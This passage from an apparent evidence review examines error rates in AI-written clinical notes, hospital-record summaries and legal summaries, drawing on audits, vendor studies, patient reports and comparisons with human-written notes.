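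The experiments with false passages come closer to measuring how much a document helps. Most of the models in *Three Regimes* nearly always followed the passage, and without it they would have given their remembered answers. This is good evidence that a document helps when it states the answer plainly and the model only has to report it. The experiments don't measure how much a document helps with a full summary, where the model also has to choose what to include and reword it.

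A researcher could ask a model to summarize a famous judgment first from memory and then from the text, and compare the number of errors. That test is impossible for many summaries, such as those of yesterday's consultation or an unpublished witness statement, because the model has no memory of the source. A doctor or lawyer deciding how carefully to check such a summary needs the absolute error rate for documents of that kind.

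## Notes written from medical consultations

AI scribe software transcribes the consultation, and a language model then summarizes that transcript rather than a document someone supplied. A note can therefore accurately summarize the transcript and still be wrong about what the doctor and patient said.

### From speech to signature

A microphone in the room or in the clinician's phone records the conversation. Software transcribes the recording and labels the speakers. A language model then summarizes the transcript under the headings of a clinical note, and the clinician corrects the draft and signs it.

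*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes a system at Stanford Health Care in which doctors record consultations with a phone app. Within minutes, the software fills in the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes a scribe that Singapore General Hospital built itself. The scribe labels the speaker and language of every word, and GPT-4o turns the mixed-language transcript into a note.

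An AI scribe that works only from an audio recording can miss details that nobody says aloud. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, researchers gave a scribe video as well as sound while pharmacists took simulated medication histories. The scribe still made 46 errors in 2,160 details. Most were wrong details rather than missing ones, and some may have come from products that look alike, such as 145 mg and 160 mg tablets.

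Speech recognition can then drop a word or mistake it for a similar one. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a research review, warns that such errors may particularly affect speakers from underrepresented groups. One missing word can reverse a note's meaning. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that a patient in England received a false diagnosis of demyelination, the nerve damage behind multiple sclerosis, because an AI scribe had dropped the first word of "null demyelination". Either the speech recognition or the language model could have dropped the word, and the finished note would not show which.

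A flawed transcript doesn't always lead to a flawed note. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, reviewers rated the transcripts and notes of six AI scribes separately. Two scribes often repeated or omitted words in their transcripts but produced excellent notes. Another produced an excellent transcript but only a good note. The language model can apparently repair some transcript errors by filling in likely words, but the same process also produces false details.

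The clinician's sign-off is the last safeguard against errors in AI-written notes. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires users to check each note before adding it to a patient's record. Brady (2026) says in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that clinicians are liable for errors in their notes whether or not they used AI, although no public malpractice case had involved a scribe by September 2026.

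A doctor can check the draft against the transcript, but can catch errors in the transcript itself only by using the recording or their own memory. Memory may not be enough, since some clinicians say they don't recognize their own notes when they next see the patient, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*.

### GPT-4 notes checked sentence by sentence

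Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested only the drafting step. They gave GPT-4 transcripts of mock consultations and tried 18 configurations that differed in the prompt or procedure. Each produced 25 notes, for a total of 450 notes and 12,999 sentences.

Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported every sentence of each note, and whether the note covered every clinically relevant sentence of the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

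| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Share of sentences | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

"Hallucination" here covers distortions as well as insertions. Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications and 56 negated something clinically relevant. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the section that sets out what colleagues and the patient should do next.

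Asgari and colleagues emphasize that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. But there were so many more omissions that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The real gap may be smaller, because several omitted sentences can concern the same fact. Even so, a doctor who looked only for invented statements would probably have missed most of the major errors.

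The 1.47% is an average across better and worse procedures. In one configuration, GPT-4 broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from those. That configuration produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. It also had 47 major omissions, compared with 24 major omissions for a structured prompt without the extra step. Listing the facts first seems to be a poor way to write a note, although it helps AI judges find gaps in a finished one.

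Better instructions reduced the errors. One of the best prompts required GPT-4 to include important negative findings, preserve quantities and write "unknown" for missing information. The 25 notes written with this prompt contained one major hallucination and ten major omissions. Notes from another configuration, which used fixed fields, contained two major hallucinations and no major omissions.

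The researchers describe these results as better than human performance. They cite an earlier study in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions. But a different team counted those errors, and the comparison uses the best of 18 configurations, chosen after the results were known. Notes that the company's own clinicians wrote from the transcripts had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions.

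All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and their baseline prompts came from its product. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so newer models may do better. But they gave it accurate written transcripts, so the results exclude the errors that speech recognition adds.

### A census of three commercial scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial AI scribes. The researchers, from the company behind the study of AI judges and omissions, had each scribe write up the same 142 consultations: 57 recorded British primary care consultations between real doctors and actors, 45 American outpatient visits, and 40 consultations that the researchers wrote. In 30 of those 40, they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle.

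Scribe A generated two versions of each note from transcripts, while Scribes B and C used audio. The researchers captured only Scribe C's note for one consultation, so the total was 565 notes.

AI models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 examined each note 12 times, usually looking for one kind of error at a time. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately reviewed each of those against the full transcript, under instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so. GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. That left 618 findings, in 177 notes (31.3% of the total).

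The planted details did not inflate the overall failure rate. Verified failures appeared in 43.4% of notes from the British recordings and 28.3% from the American visits, compared with 18.3% from the researchers' invented scenarios with planted details and 13.5% from their other invented scenarios. Without the invented scenarios, the overall rate would have been 36.8%.

All three products had a substantial failure rate: 21.3% of notes for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Transcription errors may explain part of the difference, because Scribe A did not have to transcribe speech. The products also differ in other ways, and the researchers warn against ranking them.

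The five largest groups of failures account for more than half of the findings. The same error often appeared more than once across the 12 examinations, so there are fewer distinct errors than findings.

| Failure | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | The doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave the dose as 500 mg. |
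| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | A patient who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman". |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 32 | The doctor suspected gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the advice that followed. |
| Invented date | 44 | 20 | Pain that "started yesterday" began on "August 9, 2026" in the note. |
| Invented examination | 42 | 13 | The note of a telephone call included findings from a physical examination. |

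Some of these errors could lead to the wrong treatment. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but Scribe B's note listed an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In a telephone consultation, the doctor said aloud that an examination would come at this point but wasn't possible. Scribe C's note still included an examination section describing the patient's rash.

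The scribes also recorded treatments that doctors had only suggested as if they had been given. One doctor offered a choice of two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed. Another suggested a thumb splint (a spica) and immediately changed to a wrist brace, but Scribe A's note included "Thumb spica applied". Someone checking that note for invented details could miss the error, because the splint is mentioned in the transcript.

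The test probably made invented patient identities and invented dates more common than they would be in a clinic. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which might have supplied the name and sex. In normal use, a scribe can also legitimately work out the date of "yesterday", but these products used the date of the researchers' test. Excluding invented identities reduces the share of faulty notes from 31.3% to 27.3%, and excluding invented dates as well reduces it to 24.8%. Neither figure is an estimate of the rate with a patient record, because a record might not prevent all of these errors and might prevent others.

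Two clinicians checked samples of the possible errors without knowing which ones the AI reviewers had accepted. A doctor on the research team judged 20 of 21 accepted errors to be genuine, and an outside clinician judged 12 of 12 genuine. But the samples also included 13 possible errors that the AI reviewers had rated important and then rejected, and the clinicians judged all of those genuine too.

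The AI reviewers may therefore have thrown out many real errors. Clinicians may also tend to agree whenever someone tells them something is an error. When Bergman and colleagues (2026) asked ten clinicians whether flagged errors were genuine, agreement among them was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The same notes under a looser standard

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their review standard had affected the count. They had Claude Opus 5 re-review 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes, this time telling it to accept an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The share of candidates it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, although the model, notes and transcripts were the same.

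| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidate errors accepted | Notes with an accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Accept if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The looser review kept every error that the full panel had accepted and added 889 more. Neither result is the true error rate, because the two instructions serve different purposes. A doctor about to sign a note needs to know whether anything in it should be corrected, and the looser review found something to correct in nearly every note. The stricter figure is more useful to a hospital that is mainly worried about indefensible errors.

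Even the strict figure depends on the reviewer. With the same instruction, GPT-5.5 found an error in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5, so a team that relied on GPT-5.5 might have reported an error in more than half of the notes. When Bergman and colleagues evaluated a single product on 385 consultations, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians reviewing without its help found errors in 6.2%.

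These differences matter to anyone buying a scribe. NHS England requires organizations that adopt one to obtain the supplier's error rate, but according to Fox and colleagues, it does not provide a standard for measuring that rate. A supplier could therefore honestly report either a low or a high rate for the same notes.

### Omissions in other audits

The strict standard also affected which errors seemed most common. The panel accepted 32.2% of the proposed errors in doses and measurements, which a reviewer can check against the transcript. It accepted only 6.1% of the candidates from the search for omissions, where it is more debatable whether the missing fact belonged in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had turned down ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Omissions made up 23.1% of all accepted findings after the researchers sorted them by type.

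Human reviewers have found that omissions make up a much higher share of errors. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), trainee doctors read scripted consultations aloud to two commercial scribes and flagged errors in the resulting notes. Two reviewers then sorted the errors into types. Omissions accounted for 83% of one product's 66 errors and 54% of the other's 61.

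The same reviewers assessed both products, so different review standards cannot explain that gap. Irrelevant or misplaced text made up 25% of errors for the product with the smaller share of omissions and 6% for the other. Additions made up only 11% and 4% of their errors. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, also found mostly omissions when they tested seven products on eight scripted consultations.

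These percentages describe the mix of errors, so a product could have a large share of omissions because it rarely made other mistakes. Counting the notes that contain an omission avoids this problem. In Taylor and colleagues (2026), physicians evaluated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found an accidental omission in 18%. In the census, the figure was 15.4%. Both are probably too low, since the census excluded doubtful cases and physicians can easily overlook something missing from their own notes.

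### Reports from patients and hospitals

All of these audits except Taylor and colleagues' used recorded or simulated consultations, so they can't show how many errors remain in real records after a clinician has signed them. Some errors clearly do remain. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by the official patient watchdog Healthwatch England, includes 44 accounts that members of the public sent it. Several patients had noticed errors that their clinicians had missed. One, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and eventually had it corrected.

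In August 2026, Stanciuc reported more cases that the watchdog had collected, including examples of all three types of error. One note left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. Another replaced the drug the doctor had prescribed with one that had a similar name. According to a third, the doctor had told the patient to continue taking Prozac, but the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it.

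Accounts that people volunteer cannot show how often errors occur. Patients with a problem have more reason to write in, although one person reported that a letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Many patients will never read their notes or know that a scribe wrote them. Healthwatch England also commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026. Nearly 90% of those who had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used, though in many cases there may not have been one.

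The poll also found that 69% would be more comfortable with scribes if clinicians clearly committed to checking the notes. England's health service uses 27 different scribes, according to Stanciuc, and the British medicines regulator has not classified them as medical devices. Fox and colleagues explain that the regulator's position on scribes that summarize consultations is based on clinicians reviewing the notes. The case for leaving these products outside medical device regulation therefore depends partly on the fourth premise, that the reader will catch errors.

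Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that AI scribes recommended by the government of Ontario, Canada, regularly produced incorrect, incomplete and invented information in tests with simulated consultations. The province's auditor general warned that such errors could "potentially result in inadequate or harmful treatment plans".

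*Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026), the entry on this audit in the OECD's international database of AI incidents, includes an explanation labelled as AI-generated. It states that the auditor's findings and evidence of the scribes' use "confirm realized harm", directly or indirectly. The entry also notes that a government official disputes how serious the problem is. Simulated consultations can show that a product makes dangerous errors, but not that those errors harmed a patient, so the entry seems to present the auditor's warning with more certainty than the auditor did.

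Hospitals adopt scribes mainly to save time, and the evidence on time savings is more favourable. *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters*, published on 16 September 2026, followed several kinds of clinicians at more than one hospital site before and after they began to use a scribe, and found that it reduced the burden of documentation. Other changes during the same period could have affected the result, but it agrees with earlier research. *AI Scribes*, an editorial on a group of studies, treats the time savings as likely in primary care and outpatient clinics and regards safety as the harder question. Clinicians would lose some of the time saved if they checked every draft against its transcript.

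### Notes written by people

Doctors' own notes contain errors too, as the study of AI judges and omissions found. Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* describes a survey in which people reported wrong personal details and missing diagnoses, treatments and medications. To tell whether AI scribes make records worse, we need to compare their error rate with the rate of similar mistakes in notes written by people. The census doesn't allow that comparison, because nobody wrote notes by hand for the same consultations and put them through the same review.

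Some studies compare AI notes with physicians' notes on the same consultations. In one such study, from a scribe vendor, Palm and colleagues (2025) found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The vendor had no obvious reason to make its own product look worse, so the direction of the result is more believable. The size of the gap is less certain, because reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about each note. Doctors may also write down things they saw or already knew but didn't say aloud, and a reviewer relying on a recording or transcript could mistake these for hallucinations.

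Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standardized primary care cases. Thirty raters, who did not know whether a person or AI had written each note, scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. Their rating scale, a version of the common PDQI-9, can be unreliable. In an earlier study, two people used it to score the same 220 emergency department notes, and their scores had almost no correlation (0.07, where 1 would be perfect). Averaging the scores of 30 raters reduces this problem, and random disagreement alone would be unlikely to put AI behind on every aspect. But five cases are too few to represent primary care.

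Other comparisons are more favorable to AI scribes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reviewers scored 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The scribe did better mainly because its notes were more thorough and better organized. It scored slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 out of 5, compared with 4.83), but 18 pairs are too few to establish a difference that small.

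For some doctors, the alternative to an AI scribe is the human scribe they already have. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a comparison of the two across 710 emergency department visits. The notes were similar in quality for adults, but the AI notes were worse for children. Physicians also wrote more of the note themselves and spent more time on it when they used AI.

The comparisons differ on whether AI or human notes are better, partly because the human notes were written under different conditions. A clinician working from a transcript can see the whole conversation, while a doctor in a busy clinic may write from memory between patients. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether notes from AI scribes contain more or fewer inaccuracies than those clinicians write themselves.

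Errors in human-written notes weaken the case against AI scribes. On Palm and colleagues' figures, a clinic that switched to AI would have 11 more notes with a hallucination in every 100, rather than the 31 more it would have if human notes contained none. The clinic might accept that increase if the AI notes were also more complete or if using AI gave doctors more time with patients. If human notes were worse than AI notes, refusing to use a scribe would put patients at risk.

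The same comparison matters when a clinic decides whether to buy the scribe, but it doesn't reduce the checking that an AI draft needs. On those figures, a doctor who signs 100 drafts still has 31 with a hallucination to find, as well as any with omissions, even though physicians would have written 20 faulty notes themselves.

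## Summaries of hospital records

While an AI scribe writes up one conversation, a summary of a hospital record has to combine many notes, which different people wrote on different days, sometimes copying from one another. Hospitals use AI to write two kinds of these summaries. A hospital-course summary, the narrative part of a discharge summary, describes a patient's stay for their next doctor. A chart summary briefly describes a patient's history for a clinician, who often has not met the patient yet.

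A doctor who has looked after a patient all week can correct a draft summary of the hospital stay partly from memory, but a clinician who doesn't know the patient can check a chart summary only against the record.

### Why a record is harder to summarize than a conversation

Suppose a patient arrives on Monday short of breath, and the emergency doctor writes "probable pneumonia". On Wednesday a scan shows a blood clot in the lung instead. On Thursday a junior doctor copies Monday's assessment into a new note and adds a line about the patient's appetite. A model that relies on the latest note will now report the outdated diagnosis, and so may one that goes by how often each diagnosis appears.

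Record systems make this kind of copying easy. The "copy forward" function causes much of the incoherence in traditional discharge summaries, according to *Discharging the (Old) Discharge Summary*, a column for medical staff at the hospital group Catholic Health. Notes have also become 60% longer in a decade, according to research cited in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026).

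A model also has to work out how events in separate notes relate to one another. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a test on simulated primary care records, an AI summary reported that a doctor had raised a patient's dose of diabetes medication "due to worsening control". The doctor had raised it only because the patient tolerated the lower dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show worse control. Reviewers found 11 errors of fact in the AI summaries and 12 in those by clinicians.

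Some records are too long for an AI system to read in full. Kahl and colleagues had ten doctors at UC San Diego Health try a chart summary tool from Epic, a large supplier of electronic record systems. The tool used the original GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, including the summary. The doctors' comments mentioned such limits 27 times, and one doctor complained that the tool had covered only two notes.

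Newer models accept far more text, but they can still leave out facts they have read. Some of the San Diego omissions came from notes the tool had read, such as one recording that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (September 2026) reports that models now rarely hallucinate when answering questions about a record, but still often leave out relevant facts, particularly when the answer is scattered across several parts of the record.

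A length limit also makes it unclear what the source is. The user assumes the summary covers the patient's record, but the model may have received only two notes. The summary can then be a faithful and complete account of those notes but omit the patient's most important diagnosis, and anyone who checks it against the same notes will miss the omission.

### From one note to a whole stay

An early test at the University of California, San Francisco avoided most of these difficulties by using one note per patient. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summarize the emergency doctor's note from each of 100 visits, with instructions to add nothing to it. Two trainee emergency doctors then compared each summary with the note.

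Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries and 10% of GPT-3.5's were free of errors. Of GPT-4's summaries, 47% omitted something clinically relevant, 42% contained a hallucination and 10% contradicted the note.

The hallucination rate is partly due to how the test notes were prepared. The university had removed identifying details, and in 15 of its 48 hallucinations GPT-4 was filling in the blanks. In the most dangerous one, it supplied a diagnosis of vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", for a patient who had a migraine. Doctors' own records don't have such blanks. But GPT-4 also invented 11 follow-up arrangements with specialists, and twice it gave an interim plan as the final one. One patient's summary listed psychiatric recommendations as pending when the doctors had already decided the patient could safely go home.

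Most of the errors would have done little damage. A senior doctor rated their potential for harm at 0.57 on average, on a scale from 0 to 7, and rated only three at 4 or higher.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied summaries of whole hospital stays and added a human editor. They selected 100 general medicine admissions to NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, each lasting four to eight days. For each stay, they took the hospital course summary written by the patient's own clinicians and generated another with an Epic tool that ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

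Ten resident doctors, who were still in specialist training, edited both versions without knowing which was which. They were told to make each one complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations (hallucinated or erroneous entries). They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to edit each version. Eight senior hospital doctors, who also didn't know who had written what, then compared the edited versions, and two of them judged each pair.

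The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the clinicians' text. Small and colleagues conclude that the AI drafts were better. But editors also make fewer changes when they overlook errors, and the senior doctors' ratings suggest that this explains some of the difference. The senior doctors made 200 comparisons. They judged that the clinicians' version had fewer confabulations in 52 and the AI version had fewer in 19, and they saw no difference in the other 129.

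These confabulations remained after a doctor who had just read the record edited the summary. The study doesn't show how many the residents removed, so it gives no detection rate. Small and colleagues name the study's design and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as possible causes. In their commentary *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (2025), Subramanian and Rosner point out that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may be too little time to find subtle errors.

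The overall ratings were similar, but only because the study added four separate scores together. Each score could range from −10 to 10, with positive numbers favoring the AI version.

| Quality | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Complete | +3.00 |
| Concise | −1.02 |
| Cohesive | +0.70 |
| Free of confabulations | −0.98 |
| Total | +1.70 |

The total is not significantly different from zero. The differences in completeness and confabulation are both statistically significant, but in opposite directions. Adding them assumes that a fuller account of the stay can make up for a false statement in it, and whether it can depends on the statement. Most of the confabulations seem to have been minor, since the senior doctors considered the clinicians' version only slightly better in 43 of the 52 comparisons. Small and colleagues did not assess whether any of the confabulations could have harmed a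 patient.

Some of the errors came from a workaround that newer models don't need. The records of the stays were too long for GPT-4 to read at once, so the tool summarized each note, combined those into daily summaries, and then summarized what had changed from one day to the next. The final draft, built from these summaries, often put events in the wrong order.

Other comparisons also find AI summaries close to doctors' overall but weaker in some respects. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior doctors reviewed summaries of 100 inpatient stays in San Francisco without knowing who had written each one. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, the reviewers had no overall preference. The AI summaries were more concise and coherent but less comprehensive, and they were more likely to contain errors, though these had little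 potential for harm.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both AI and physicians, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones. They rejected nine of the AI summaries. The total scores did not reflect that about three times as many AI summaries fell short of full trust.

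### Drafts in daily use at Stanford

Those studies asked doctors to review summaries for research, but in a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026, Stanford researchers let doctors use AI drafts for their own patients. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the pilot, which ran for ten weeks in a 24-bed unit with 11 hospital doctors. Each morning the doctors received a draft hospital course for every patient by email, and could use, edit or ignore it.

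The tool, MedAgentBrief, ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It drafted each summary, refined it, checked it for hallucinations and linked each statement to its source note, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Of 384 patients who went home during the pilot, 219 (57%) had a discharge summary that contained some of the tool's text.

The doctors gave detailed feedback on 100 unedited drafts. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm, 11 as having potential for mild harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. They reported different errors from those in the San Francisco emergency study.

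| Summaries with at least one | GPT-4, single emergency notes | Gemini 2.5 Pro, hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 47% | 25% |
| Inaccuracy | 10% | 20% |
| Hallucination | 42% | 2% |

At least 53 of the 100 Stanford drafts had no reported error, compared with 33 of GPT-4's summaries, although the Stanford task was harder. The fall in hallucinations is probably mostly real, because the model was newer, the tool checked its own drafts, and the doctors knew the patients. But the San Francisco reviewers searched every section of each summary for errors, while the Stanford doctors reported what they noticed during a working day and would have found omissions especially hard to spot.

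The sample probably also favored the better drafts. The doctors gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't. If they rejected some drafts for poor quality, the ratings mostly leave those out.

Missing detail was the main concern, and epocrates gives three reasons for it. Some events happened after the tool had written its overnight draft. Some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the notes the tool read. In other cases, the model had the information but didn't identify it as important. All three problems leave the patient's next doctor without the missing facts. A later draft could fix the first problem and access to more of the record could fix the second, but the third requires a better summarizer.

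The problem in the draft with the moderate rating was an omission, not an invented treatment. The draft correctly stated that the patient had switched from intravenous antibiotics to tablets. But it left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course, and that the tablets were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A doctor reading it would naturally think the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk, so even this one serious rating is disputed.

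The doctors believed that a draft saved them more than ten minutes, but the system's logs showed savings of three minutes at most, which was not statistically significant. Their burnout scores fell. April Liang, a Stanford doctor and one of the researchers, found the drafts most useful for complex patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before they went home. A draft saves the most reading in such cases, but a doctor who has just met the patient is also less likely to notice what it omits.

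The results apply to one tool in one unit. Stanford switched MedAgentBrief off in April 2026 to make way for a similar product from the supplier of its record system, and the pilot is little evidence of how safe the replacement is. Many hospitals get their AI this way. IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026), which argues for independent evaluation, cites a survey in which 80% of US hospitals that used AI had models from their record supplier.

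### A tool that used 6% of the notes

An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues evaluates one of these built-in products, Epic's IP Insights, across a system of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the preprint's figures. The researchers used software to split 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual claims and compare them with the record. The software flagged 11.79% of the claims as hallucinations, which is the 12% in the headline.

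The average summary made about 60 claims, and the software flagged about seven of them. The share of summaries with at least one flagged claim is therefore probably far higher than the 12% the headline seems to imply.

Doctors checked the software's judgments on 295 claims from five other summaries and disagreed with about nine, or 3%. If the software errs at that rate and always in the same direction, the true share of hallucinated claims could be about 9% or about 15%, depending on the direction. Five summaries are too few to show how well the software works for unusual patients.

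The rate is far higher than in the study by Asgari and colleagues, who found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences in GPT-4's consultation notes, or in the Stanford study, where doctors reported them in only two of 100 drafts. The studies used different tools and records, and they also counted errors differently. Software that tests 60 claims one at a time will flag small discrepancies that a busy doctor would overlook or accept.

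IP Insights used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. The low percentage isn't necessarily a fault, because many notes repeat earlier ones or concern unrelated problems. A good human summary might also draw on only a few of them.

The choice of notes may matter more than the number. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers rated one-line AI summaries above those by physicians for accuracy, completeness and usefulness, and the quality held steady as the number of notes rose. When the record contained scan reports and heart ultrasounds, the AI summaries were better if the tool had selected them than if it had skipped them. A tool that reads 6% of the notes may do well if it picks the right ones, but it cannot report an allergy that appears only in a note it skipped.

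Bodanki and colleagues also generated 385 summaries a second time, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Two good summaries can reasonably include different details, but a doctor who reads only one can't know what the other would have included. Of the clinicians surveyed, 45.9% were comfortable relying on the tool with little verification, which is high given that the summaries contain about seven flagged claims each.

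### When an error enters the record

All these studies compare a summary with the record, so a summary that repeats a mistake in the record counts as correct. In the census of AI scribes by Fox and colleagues, one scribe listed an aspirin allergy after the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, which is an insertion. If a doctor signed that note and a hospital later used AI to summarize the patient's record, a summary that listed the allergy would count as faithful, because the record would already contain it.

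An admitting doctor might then copy the allergy into a new note. The claim would appear under two doctors' names, and a reader could easily take the second note as confirmation of the first. Correcting the original note would not correct the copy. Epic has added links from each fact in its hospital-course drafts to the note behind it, which helps a doctor find errors the draft introduced, but here the link would lead to a real note that lists the allergy. To find the mistake, a doctor would need information from outside the notes, such as the patient's own account or the original recording.

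Existing AI products already make it possible for one tool to summarize text that another drafted. Epic's hospital-course tool drafts text for discharge summaries, and the chart summary tool that Kahl and colleagues tested reads discharge summaries.

Evidence supports several of the separate steps. A scribe's error put a false diagnosis of demyelination in the English patient's record, and in the NYU study some errors survived a doctor's editing. Clinicians have long copied text from note to note. Repeated rewriting can also make errors worse, as it did when the NYU tool muddled the order of events.

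Experiments show that models often accept false statements in medical text. Research at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, found that models "can treat confident medical language as true by default", as researcher Eyal Klang put it (HIT Consultant, 2026). An earlier Mount Sinai test used 300 short patient cases, each containing one made-up detail, such as a fake laboratory result. *Clinical AI Hallucination* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Respan, reports that six models repeated or elaborated on these details in up to 83% of cases. A faithful summary would also repeat the false detail, but elaborating on it adds another error.

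On this evidence, an AI error could plausibly pass through later notes and summaries and change a patient's treatment, but none of these studies followed that sequence from start to finish. HIT Consultant also describes it only as something that might happen if a summarizer processes a record containing a mistake. More cases may come to light through ECRI, a US patient safety organization. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it began accepting reports of AI-related risks from healthcare providers in August. However, to report such a case, someone would have to notice the mistake and trace it back through the copies to the AI draft.

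## Summaries of legal documents

An AI summary of a judgment, contract, deposition or court filing can misstate the document even when the user supplies it. This is a different error from the invented citations that made courts wary of AI. Those come from legal research, when someone asks a model to find cases supporting a point and it makes up a plausible name and reference.

### Invented cases and misreported ones

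*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which public chatbots answered questions about federal court cases from memory. GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Because the models were not summarizing supplied documents, these percentages are not error rates for summaries. Models have improved greatly since that study, although hallucinations still appeared in prominent law firms' court filings in April 2026.

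Invented cases and misreported rulings need different checks. A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for it in a legal database. If a summary attributes the wrong ruling to a real judgment, the same search will find the judgment and may reassure the lawyer, who can only catch the mistake by reading the judgment.

Models can also get a citation wrong when they have the right details. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) gave models all the information they needed to cite a source in the standard American legal style. In rare cases, the models made serious errors, such as naming the wrong parties, court or date. Lawyers make similar errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) lists small mistakes in original court briefs. For example, one brief quoted "so theoretical and broad" where the correct words were "so abstract and sweeping".

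### Small changes with legal effects

A summary of a contract can keep the "surface meaning while losing legal force", as *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) puts it. The table shows how this might happen, using invented sentences from Ms Okafor's lease and an appeal court's judgment in her case.

| Change | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Remark becomes holding | The landlord must pay because the lease covers pipes. We might have said the same if it did not. | Landlords must pay for damp from pipes, whatever the lease says. |
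| Allegation becomes finding | Ms Okafor alleges that the landlord ignored two earlier complaints. | The landlord ignored two earlier complaints. |
| Lost qualification | The landlord must pay £600 unless the repairs are complete by 1 May. | The landlord must pay £600. |
| Wrong date | Any further appeal must reach the court within 28 days of 20 May. | Any further appeal must reach the court within 28 days of 30 May. |
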